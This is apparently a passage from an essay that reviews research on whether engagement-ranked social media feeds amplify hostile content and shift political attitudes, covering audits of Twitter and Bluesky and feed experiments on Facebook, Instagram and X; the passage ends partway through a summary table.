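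That comparison describes an earlier period. According to the Weidenbaum Center's *Where Americans get and trust political information*, 62% of Americans aged 65 and over now use social media for political information in a given week. Even in the earlier period, feeds could have affected older people indirectly, if young people passed on their hostility or if politicians and television channels became more extreme to suit an online audience. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Boxell and colleagues accept both possibilities but say that these indirect effects would have to be "quite large" for the internet to be the main driver of polarisation. They are right that an indirect effect is normally smaller than a direct one. But this case may be an exception, because people who don't use social media also hear politicians who change their tone to get shared online.

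Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro extended the argument to other countries in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024). They used 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies, all with widespread internet use by the end of the period. Affective polarisation rose in six countries and fell in the other six, though the fall was statistically clear only in Sweden and Germany.

| Change in the gap, degrees per decade | Whole period | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
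|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

The table's last column supports this case less well than the first, which people who cite the study usually mention. After 2000, the gap tended to widen in every country except Britain and Germany, and in the United States it widened more than three times as fast as before. These later estimates are rough, since most rest on three to seven surveys, and only the American rise is statistically clear. The period also begins well before ranked feeds existed. The table shows that polarisation can rise without feeds and that widespread internet use doesn't always increase it, but it doesn't rule out that feeds contributed to the recent American increase.

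Other evidence suggests that digital media have some effect on polarisation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that social media use and internet use both increased polarisation in studies that could test cause and effect in established democracies. This result is compatible with Boxell and colleagues' claim, which is only that the internet is not the main cause.

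### Party leaders and television

Boxell and colleagues found that, across 12 countries, affective polarisation rose most where the parties' politicians had moved furthest apart. They found no such link with the share of people who get news online. They warn against drawing firm conclusions from so few countries. The influence could also run both ways, since politicians may become more extreme because their voters have.

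In the United States, television remains a major channel between politicians and voters. Williams cites a survey in which 57% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents said they regularly got news from Fox News, about twice as many as named the next most popular source. Guess said that Americans still spend far more time watching television than using social media, and that television seems to affect political attitudes at least somewhat more strongly.

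This is in some tension with another of the sceptics' arguments, that people are hard to persuade. Nyhan, interviewed by the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, cited tests of 59 political advertisements that found "minimal effect after minimal effect". If advertisements barely move people, why would Fox News or a party leader do better? Williams answers that people do update their beliefs when they hear from a source they trust, although the effects are often small and fade. Someone who watches the same trusted presenter every evening hears the message again before its effect has faded. But the same could be true of a trusted account in a daily feed, so this doesn't favour television in particular.

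Feeds may also influence what television and party leaders say. Iyer and Schroeder (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles*, argue that feeds may do the most harm this way. Guess also considers effects on political elites one of the most important open questions. He noted that fewer than a quarter of American adults used Twitter in 2023, but that politicians and journalists were heavily over-represented there and learned from each other what was important.

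### Health: following the leader

COVID-19 gave people a strong reason to look for information, and the World Health Organization warned of an "infodemic", a flood of information that was not all reliable. To see where people went, Altay, Nielsen and Fletcher (2022), in *Quantifying the “infodemic”*, combined ratings of about 3,600 news outlets with data on website visits and Facebook engagement in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. Google supported their access to the visit data.

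Visits to news sites rose by 22% in 2020, mostly in the first half of the year, and untrustworthy outlets received only 2.3% of the year's total. In the United States, trustworthy outlets gained about 37 billion visits and untrustworthy ones about 2 billion. The untrustworthy outlets grew faster in percentage terms, by 32% against 24%, but from a much lower base. Press Gazette found the same among the 100 largest English-language news sites.

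Untrustworthy outlets did better on Facebook, where they received 14% of engagement with news pages, six times their share of website visits. In the United States, their share of engagement rose from 17% in 2019 to 20% in 2020. Some of the difference between Facebook and website visits reflects the gap between what people share and what they read, and Altay and colleagues could not measure how many people saw each post. We would also expect a difference if Facebook's ranking favoured such outlets, and we can't separate the two explanations with these data.

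Most people got most of their pandemic news from reputable outlets, but Democrats and Republicans still divided over the virus, so false stories are unlikely to be the main explanation for the divide. Vaccine-sceptical material also had a small audience before the pandemic. Budak and colleagues report that less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of it from 2016 to 2019, and that opposition to vaccines is as old as vaccines themselves.

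Sceptics argue that a fringe position became partisan because leaders took sides and their supporters followed. This can happen without anyone reading anything false. Supporters can learn where their party stands from an accurate report that its leader refuses to wear a mask, whether they see it on the evening news or on Facebook. On this account, feeds would matter if they showed people their leaders' positions more often than television did, or if leaders took those positions partly because of the reactions they got online.

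## Do ranked feeds show more hostile and partisan material?

Researchers can't tell from counts of likes and shares how much hostility a recommender adds, because a recommender had already influenced who saw most of those posts. They have to audit the feeds themselves by recording what a recommender shows, classifying each item and comparing the result with what people would have seen under another ranking rule.

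Some researchers create fake accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what appears in their feeds. This gives them full control, but no real person's tastes shape the feed, so it may not resemble any real user's. Others ask real users to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. Those feeds are realistic, but the ranking has already adapted to each user's past behaviour, so the audit measures the combined effect of the software and the user.

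### Compared with what?

Amplification depends on the baseline:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of the ranked feed}}{\text{share of the baseline}} - 1$$

Suppose that hostile posts make up 8% of someone's ranked feed. The other numbers below are also invented.

| Baseline | Hostile share of the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of everything on the platform | 5% | +60% |
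| A chronological feed of the accounts the person follows | 10% | −20% |
| The posts the person says they want | 2% | +300% |

A critic could truthfully report the first or third figure, and the company could truthfully report the second. Comparing the feed with the random sample shows whether it misrepresents what people post. Comparing it with the chronological feed shows what ranking adds to the user's own choice of accounts. The third baseline shows whether the feed serves its user, but only if people know what they want and are willing to admit it.

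Most researchers compare the ranked feed with the chronological feed, which a company could easily switch to. But past ranking has also influenced the chronological feed, because people find some of the accounts they follow through recommendations and because ranking affects what people post (the supply effect). If ranking has made posts angrier in both feeds, an audit that compares them will understate ranking's influence.

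### Twitter in February 2023

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter without the company's help. They recruited 806 American users, who could take part up to four times in just over two weeks. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, while an overlay stopped the person from reading them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two feeds mixed in random order.

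| Share of political tweets that... | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| express anger | 52% | 62% |
| express hostility towards the author's opponents | 38% | 46% |
| come from the reader's own side | 48% | 50% |
| come from the other side | 11% | 16% |

Among political tweets, the shares of angry and of hostile tweets were each about a fifth higher in the ranked feed. Partisan readers may see hostility where others don't, so the researchers also had a language model, GPT-4, judge the tweets. The results were much the same.

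The last two rows are evidence against a filter bubble. Twitter's ranking showed people more tweets from both sides, but the increase was larger for the other side than for their own. Facebook's ranking also increased both kinds of content, but increased content from the reader's own side more, according to a 2023 experiment that Milli and colleagues cite. The ranked tweets were also more partisan overall, which agrees with earlier work, including a Twitter experiment by Huszár and colleagues (2022).

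After reading a tweet, participants said whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Participants gave these answers moments after reading a single tweet, so their reactions may not last.

Ten tweets is about a third of a typical session, which another audit put at about 30 tweets. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The timing was unusual too, because on 14 February, in the middle of the study, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter had built a special system to show users Elon Musk's tweets first. The study is good evidence that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility that month, but X has changed its formula many times since.

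### What users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Participants preferred the ranked feed to the chronological one by only 0.06 standard deviations, even though Twitter's ranking greatly increases the time people spend on the site. They liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking therefore selected political tweets that people reacted to but would rather not have seen.

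The researchers then used these answers to build a new feed, which kept the ten tweets each person most wanted from the 20 or so they had rated. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranked feed. But nearly all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common in both feeds.

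This is a problem for critics who blame the hostility on a gap between what people click on and what they value. People did object to hostile tweets, but mostly to those aimed at them. A platform that showed users what they said they wanted might give them a more one-sided feed with just as many insults about their opponents. However, Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked about half of the available tweets, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

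When asked which tweets they wanted, people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed based on these answers satisfied people just as well, contained much less divisive material and was no longer more one-sided. A platform choosing from thousands of posts instead of 20 would have many more ties to break.

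Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) also describe a mismatch between ranking and values on X. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, they trace it to conflicts between values in engagement itself. Replies may be one source of these conflicts, because X's published code weights them far more heavily than likes. A like usually signals approval, but people also reply to posts they object to. Testing this would require X to lower the weight of replies for some users and see whether the mismatch shrinks.

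### Three feeds on Bluesky

Outside researchers can't change the ranking on X or Facebook. Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets anyone build a feed and offer it to users. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, recruited 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky. They randomly assigned each person one of three feeds for eight weeks, starting before the US presidential election of November 2024 and ending after it:

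- The engagement feed started from the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week. It then picked those most similar to posts the participant had engaged with before.
- The chronological feed put the newest posts first. Unlike the usual kind, it drew on a sample of posts from the whole of Bluesky.
- The "diversified extremity" feed started from the same popular posts as the engagement feed. It lowered political posts that seemed toxic or came from people who had posted more than five times that day, and raised political posts that seemed constructive.

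The engagement feed showed more toxic posts, political posts and posts expressing moral outrage than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that outrage and political content increased most, by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the same university's business school, gives a post-election increase of 57.3% for political posts, so the 80% probably refers to outrage. Nearly a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political. If the chronological feed had the same share, a 57.3% increase would bring it to almost four posts in ten.

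These increases are larger than those on Twitter, but the two studies measured different things. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. The Bluesky researchers used a baseline close to a random sample of the platform, so their comparison combines the effect of ranking with the effect of showing popular posts instead of ordinary ones. Milli and colleagues also counted hostile tweets as a share of political tweets, whereas the Bluesky researchers counted political and outraged posts as a share of the whole feed.

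Many of the toxic posts came from strangers, whose posts were more often toxic throughout the study. At the highest point, 15.8% of posts from accounts that participants didn't follow were toxic, compared with 10.0% from accounts they did. If the same is true elsewhere, platforms' move towards recommending posts from strangers will expose people to more hostility, even if the weights in the ranking formula stay the same.

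The researchers classified posts with software, which makes mistakes. Their toxicity detector, a Google tool, flagged a profanity-filled post celebrating a better interface for the design program Blender. Another classifier, meant to detect posts about social groups, matched human coders' labels only 62% of the time. The researchers replaced it with a language model that matched them 80% of the time, and found that the original had probably understated the amplification of such posts.

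In the paper's published peer review file, a referee objected that checking what a purpose-built feed shows is "almost like a manipulation check". That is fair for the diversified feed, which was designed to rank toxic posts lower, but less fair for the engagement feed, which amplified outrage without being designed to favour it. However, the engagement feed was much simpler than a commercial recommender and lacked, for example, X's negative weights for predicted blocks and reports. The experiment shows that a simple form of engagement-based ranking amplifies hostile material on a left-leaning network during an election, but not how much X or Facebook amplifies it.

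### What the feeds made people believe about others

Every week, Brady, Doyle and colleagues asked participants what they thought other people were like. Participants with the engagement feed gave higher estimates of how much partisans disliked the other side than participants with the chronological feed did, especially after the election. This supports part of Van Bavel's explanation, that feeds make people overestimate hostility between the parties.

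Other answers were harder to reconcile with it. Before the election, people with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts than people with the chronological feed, but their estimate of the share of toxic posts on Bluesky was 3.75 percentage points lower. Both groups overestimated the share by much more than this difference. The chronological group's estimate was about 33 points too high, so the engagement group's was slightly closer to the truth. After the election, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically clear.

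People with the engagement feed also thought other users were less tolerant of toxic political posts than people with the chronological feed did. On a 100-point scale, their estimate was 5.2 points lower before the election and 4.8 points lower after it. Their own tolerance was about 4 points lower in both periods. The researchers had expected people who saw more hostility to think it was more acceptable. William Brady, who led the study, suggested to Kellogg Insight that toxic posts often come with angry replies, which readers take as a sign that the community disapproves.

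The engagement feed made the parties seem more hostile to each other without making hostility seem normal. A person can believe that opponents hate each other and still think insults are unacceptable, though critics often treat the two effects as one.

### A feed that turned down the loudest accounts

The diversified feed showed fewer toxic, moralised and political posts than the engagement feed, both before and after the election. Some of this reduction was built in, because the formula in the paper's supplement penalises political posts for toxicity as well as for coming from frequent posters. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the reduction would have come from limiting frequent posters alone. The formula also conflicts with the account in Kellogg Insight, which attributes the reduction to limiting the influence of extreme users and says that the algorithm "wasn't specifically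 told to moderate the content".

The diversified feed was supposed to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. The researchers found two reasons. First, the engagement feed amplified moral outrage, and about 10% of the posts that the software classified as constructive also expressed outrage, typically because they made a reasoned argument and then condemned someone. Second, the frequent posters whom the diversified feed demoted wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones. A platform that demotes its most active users will therefore also demote some of its better political commentary.

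The diversified feed did not improve people's guesses about how common toxic posts were. Before the election, it raised perceived tolerance by 3.4 points, partly reversing the engagement feed's effect. After the election, people with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did. The two groups logged in about equally often, so cutting hostile posts did not visibly reduce visits over eight weeks.

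### Reactions without ranking, and searches without drift

Sceptics can reply that a ranked feed only passes on a preference that people already have. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Mosleh and colleagues (2025), who found that when the same user posts news from better and worse sources, the lower-quality news gets more engagement, even on platforms that don't rank posts. Comparing posts by the same user rules out the possibility that people who share poor news have more responsive followers.

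This result fills a gap in the evidence from Rathje and colleagues, whose share counts came from feeds that were already ranked. Low-quality news is not the same as hostile news, but the finding makes it more likely that people's reactions favour bad material even when no algorithm ranks the feed. It doesn't show that ranking is harmless, because ranking can give extra exposure to the posts users already prefer. In a chronological feed, likes don't stop newer posts from pushing a post down, though reshares can still spread it. In an engagement-based feed, the same likes can bring the post a larger audience, which then adds more likes.

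The audits of Twitter and Bluesky seem to conflict with two earlier findings. Budak and colleagues cite the finding that YouTube's recommendations rarely led to extremist channels, and Robertson and colleagues reported that Google showed strong Democrats and strong Republicans similar news.

The findings conflict mostly because the researchers measured different things. The YouTube audit counted visits to a small set of extremist channels, and the Google audit compared how partisan the news sites were. Neither would detect a senator's angry post about the other party, which is the sort of material Twitter's ranking amplified. A recommender can show people more of the ordinary arguments between the parties without showing them more fringe material.

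### How much of the hostility is the user's choice?

In the Twitter figures, 46% of political tweets were hostile in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological feed. As a rough estimate, five-sixths of the ranked feed's rate would have been there without ranking, because of the accounts people followed and what those accounts posted, and ranking added the other sixth.

That estimate probably overstates the role of choice. Some accounts in the chronological feed post attacks because ranking has rewarded attacks for years, and an audit includes those posts in its baseline. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the long-term effect of ranking may be larger than the one they measured, but no one has yet reliably estimated the difference.

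Hardly any participants in the Bluesky experiment engaged with toxic or outraged posts, and those with the engagement feed showed no general tendency to do so more often. The estimates were imprecise and, for most kinds of content, could rule out only large changes, such as engagement more than doubling or falling by well over half. If most people ignore such posts, their own clicks can't be why the posts keep appearing. Kellogg Insight reports that small groups of users produce most of the extreme content and most of the engagement with it. The engagement feed used popularity across Bluesky to decide which posts people might see, so it often followed other users' choices rather than the reader's own.

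The critics are therefore partly right about exposure. Engagement-based ranking added a moderate amount of hostile political material on Twitter in early 2023, and a simple version of it amplified outrage on Bluesky in 2024. Epstein and colleagues describe a related problem on X, and Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed also favours conservative posts. The claim that ranking hides the other side is wrong for Twitter, and little evidence supports the claim that YouTube or Google routinely leads ordinary users to extremists. These audits don't cover TikTok or Instagram, so they can't show whether either app amplifies partisan hostility.

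## Does changing the feed change political attitudes?

Researchers have tested whether feeds change political attitudes by randomly assigning volunteers to different feeds and surveying them afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the feed is the likely cause.

The results seem to conflict. Large changes to people's Facebook and Instagram feeds had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. On X, turning on the ranked feed moved opinions to the right but didn't change how people felt about the parties. Demoting hostile posts on X changed those feelings within a week.

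### Four experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Around the US election of November 2020, Meta and outside academics ran experiments that changed the live feeds of consenting users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested the chronological feed, a remedy that Haugen and other critics had called for. From 24 September to 23 December, they gave it to a randomly chosen group and left the other participants with the usual ranking. The journalist Mathew Ingram puts the sample at more than 20,000 people on Facebook and a similar number on Instagram.

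People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But they did not differ significantly from people who kept the ranked feed in affective polarisation, issue polarisation or political knowledge.

Guess also led an experiment that removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. Facebook's own staff had found reshares unusually toxic, so critics had reason to expect an effect. According to Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023), polarisation did not fall, and people ended up knowing less about politics, evidently because reshares also carry news.

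Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the filter-bubble theory on 23,377 Facebook users. For the treated group, they cut the content seen from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. These people saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably.

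The newest results from the project appeared in July 2026. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, removed posts from sources that Meta's fact-checkers had repeatedly caught publishing falsehoods. The treated group saw about 70% less content from those sources, but their attitudes and beliefs did not measurably change, even among people who had previously seen a lot of it.

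That change removed only about three of the 250 posts a typical participant saw on Facebook each day, as Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher, points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). It also left in place any misleading post whose source the fact-checkers hadn't caught at least twice. The experiment had nearly 16,000 participants and lasted three months, but its estimates for the heaviest consumers are less precise.

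A null result rules out only effects that the experiment was large enough to detect. In the Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, the economist Tom Cunningham concluded that the three experiments published in 2023 rule out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. This is a tight limit, but in 2024 the alternative rankings tested by Stray and colleagues reduced affective polarisation by about that much, so the two findings are compatible.

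Iyer and Schroeder were not surprised by the null results. They note that people have stable attitudes about issues that matter to them, and that temporarily changing one source of information often has no measurable effect when every other source stays the same. A participant whose Facebook feed changed in September 2020 still had the same friends, television channels and party.

### Was the comparison feed normal?

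Guess and colleagues compared the chronological feed with Facebook's ordinary ranking, but that ranking changed during the experiment. Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. Outsiders still don't know exactly when most of these measures began or what each one did.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, tried to measure the effect of the emergency measures with a separate dataset from Meta. They found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by around 24% in the months after 3 November 2020. Guess and colleagues had reported that untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues argue that the measures may account for a considerable part of that difference.

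As a rough estimate, if the measures cut the ranked feed's untrustworthy share by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the ranked feed would have had about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. The measures covered only about the last seven of the experiment's 13 weeks, so the real correction is probably smaller. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden some of the measures' effect.

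The objection is strong against the claim that the experiment shows that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. It is weaker against the null results on attitudes, because attitudes did not change even though the two feeds still differed greatly in how much political and uncivil content they contained and in how long people used them. But nobody knows whether attitudes would have changed if the comparison had been with Facebook's usual ranking.

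Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That caveat was about other alternatives to Facebook's usual ranking, whereas Bagchi and colleagues object that the usual ranking itself changed.

The argument later widened to Meta's role in the research. Krause and colleagues wrote that such collaborations let companies control how variables were coded. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, strongly disagreed, although they too think companies have too much power over access to data. In *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, the critics raised the emergency measures again and added that other researchers can't easily replicate findings that depend on a platform's own classifiers.

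Rizoiu notes that the lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text, but also that 12 of the 30 people who wrote the newest paper are current or former Meta employees. The project's own independent evaluator called the arrangement "independence by permission". Meta had an obvious reason to introduce emergency measures during a disputed election, so there is no need to suspect that it meant to influence the experiments. However, readers could not tell from the 2023 paper that the comparison feed had changed.

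### Turning X's ranked feed on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between the ranked For You feed and a chronological feed called Following. Gauthier and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks between July and September. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey, and about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

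Guess and colleagues could test only the effect of leaving a ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues, who studied X, could also test the effect of starting to use one, because about a quarter of their participants were already using the chronological feed and they moved roughly half of those to the ranked feed.

| Effect in standard deviations (positive = more conservative, more partisan or more engaged) | Turning the ranked feed on (1,206 people) | Turning it off (3,759 people) |
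|---|---|---|
| All opinions on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04 |
| Seeing the investigations of Donald Trump as unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 |

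The brackets give the plausible range for each effect. None of the measured effects of turning the feed off is statistically distinguishable from zero, even though that group was three times as large and its estimates were therefore more precise.

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

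The change seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but the sample was too small to establish this. If so, the ranked feed slightly increased issue polarisation, meaning the distance between the parties' opinions, without changing how warmly partisans felt towards each other.

### What people saw, and whom they followed

To see what could have caused the shift, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would have seen in each feed.

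| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Ranking increased the number of conservative posts by about a fifth and hardly changed the number of liberal ones. People's opinions moved to the right even though liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative ones. The largest political change to the feed was that posts from news organisations fell by more than half. The drop in news may have affected opinions as much as the increase in conservative activism, but the experiment can't separate the two.

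Turning on the ranked feed changes opinions, but turning it off doesn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that ranking changes whom people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts from conservative activists they have never followed, and some users then follow those activists. If they later switch to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts.

The researchers had lists of followed accounts for 2,387 participants. Among those who began on the chronological feed, 11.7% of people who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one of the conservative accounts that the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of people who stayed. After the seven weeks, conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched than for those who had stayed, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 15.5 points.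 People who left the ranked feed did not noticeably change whom they followed.

This mechanism probably explains only part of the result. The increase in people following conservative accounts was smaller than the shifts in opinion about Trump and Zelensky, so posts that the ranked feed showed from other accounts may explain much of the change in opinion. The researchers inferred that the effect persists by comparing two groups with different feed histories, rather than by switching the ranked feed on and then off for the same people.

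The ranked feed is X's default, so anyone using the chronological feed had to choose it. These users were slightly older than those on the ranked feed, more likely to be white and to have attended college, and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the groups could still differ in unmeasured personality traits, such as the desire for control. Many of the chronological users had presumably tried the ranked feed and rejected it, so their reactions may differ from a newcomer's.

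If the explanation is right, it could also account for Meta's null results. Participants had used ranked feeds for years and kept the friends, pages and groups they had gathered in that time. In a letter to *Science*, Solomon Messing of New York University warned that Facebook's recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarise people's networks, which tests of feed ranking do not change. Gauthier and colleagues note that political polarisation fell when researchers paid people to leave Facebook in 2018, which also cut them off from the accounts they followed.

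### Demoting hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) directly targeted hostile posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*. Their results, published in *Science* in 2025, come from 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser during the summer of 2024.

A browser extension intercepted each participant's ranked feed and sent it to a language model. The model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight. Before they changed the feeds, such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

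After three days with no changes to the feed, the researchers ran two experiments at the same time for a week, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the treated group saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts in line with the reader's politics, and the treated group saw 23% more hostile posts.

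On the feeling thermometer, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did (plausible range 0.15 to 4.06). People who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did (0.17 to 4.79). Both ranges almost reach zero, so either effect could be tiny, but chance is a less likely explanation because feelings moved in the predicted direction in both experiments.

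Removing nearly all the hostile posts had an effect about the same size as adding a quarter more, which is odd because removing them changed what people saw much more. Attacks from a reader's own side may do more to turn that reader against opponents, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare.

In short surveys inside the feed, people reported feeling about 5 points less angry, on a 100-point scale, when they saw fewer hostile posts, and about 5 points angrier when they saw more. The survey after the experiment found no difference in emotions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in feelings towards the other party to about three years of the national trend. They surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they could not tell how long the change lasted.

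The sample also favoured people on whom the change was likely to work, because the researchers excluded the roughly one in four candidates whose feeds were less than 5% political. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain in *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that people willing to install such an extension may not be typical either.

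The experiment gives little support for another claim Gayo Avello based on it, that platforms have an incentive to keep hostile posts because they attract engagement. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Demoting hostile posts did not measurably reduce the time people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted, though a larger experiment might have detected a small drop.

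Piccardi and colleagues compared X's usual feed with a less hostile version of it. Their experiment shows that hostile posts can affect how people feel about opponents, and that a platform could reduce this effect by demoting those posts. Because the comparison didn't include an unranked feed, it doesn't show how much of the hostility X's ranking had added.

### Hiding politicians' posts

If party leaders drive polarisation, hiding their posts might reduce it. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026), in *The Elite Effect*, tested this with a phone app that displayed people's X feeds. For about four weeks around the 2024 election, the app hid politicians' posts from one group. For a second group, it also hid posts that mentioned politicians.

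Neither group's affective polarisation changed significantly compared with a control group's. But only 648 people finished, about half of those who started, and the estimates are very imprecise. For the group that saw no posts by politicians, the plausible range runs from a fall of 0.05 standard deviations to a rise of 0.34. That range includes effects as large as any that Gauthier and colleagues found on opinions.

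The comparison also has a more basic flaw. Jaidka and colleagues describe random assignment to the three groups in their abstract, but explain in their supplement that they recruited the control group earlier than the two treated groups. So the groups may differ because of when people joined, while the election was changing what everyone saw and felt. The researchers matched participants on characteristics such as age, education and ideology, and ran checks for timing and dropout. Even so, this experiment should count for much less than the others as evidence on polarisation.

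### One-sided recommendations

Two teams tested one-sided recommendations on sites they had built. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) copied YouTube's interface and filled it with real videos. In four experiments on two political issues, nearly 9,000 people chose what to watch from either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slant had no detectable short-term effect on their policy opinions.

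Liu and colleagues go too far when they argue that the burden of proof has shifted to people who say recommendations polarise. They acknowledge that they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people, and that academic experiments can't detect very small effects. They also tested whether one-sided videos change opinions, while critics such as Stray and Iyer worry more about hostility than one-sidedness.

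Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, did find an effect on opinions. They asked 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States to read five articles about migration, choosing each from a set of six. One group chose from articles recommended because people with similar politics had liked them. For a second group, the recommender took half of the articles from the favourites of people with different politics. A third group chose from random articles. Everyone answered questions about immigration and political parties immediately afterwards.

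In both countries, the slanted recommender made political moderates' views on immigration more extreme than random articles did. Ludwig and colleagues' coefficients imply an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation for someone exactly in the political centre. The effect seemed to disappear among people with more extreme politics, but the difference between them and moderates was not statistically clear. Affective polarisation did not change in either country.

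In Germany, the balanced recommender reduced affective polarisation by about 5.5 degrees among people in the centre, but increased it among those at the extremes. The American results were too imprecise to show whether the same happened there.

Offering a balanced selection does not ensure balanced reading. Left-leaning Germans read an average of 2.84 articles out of five that matched their views with the slanted recommender and 2.82 with the balanced one, because they picked the articles they agreed with from the mixed selection. Only right-leaning participants clearly read a more mixed set when the recommender offered one. This supports the sceptics' view that users' choices can matter more than what a recommender offers.

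### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People and length | What changed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Over 20,000 on Facebook, similar on Instagram; three months | Ranked feed to chronological | None detected |
| Guess's reshares experiment | Facebook users; three months | No reshared posts | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook; three months | A third less from like-minded sources | None detected |
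| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Nearly 16,000 on Facebook and Instagram; three months | 70% less from untrustworthy sources | None detected |
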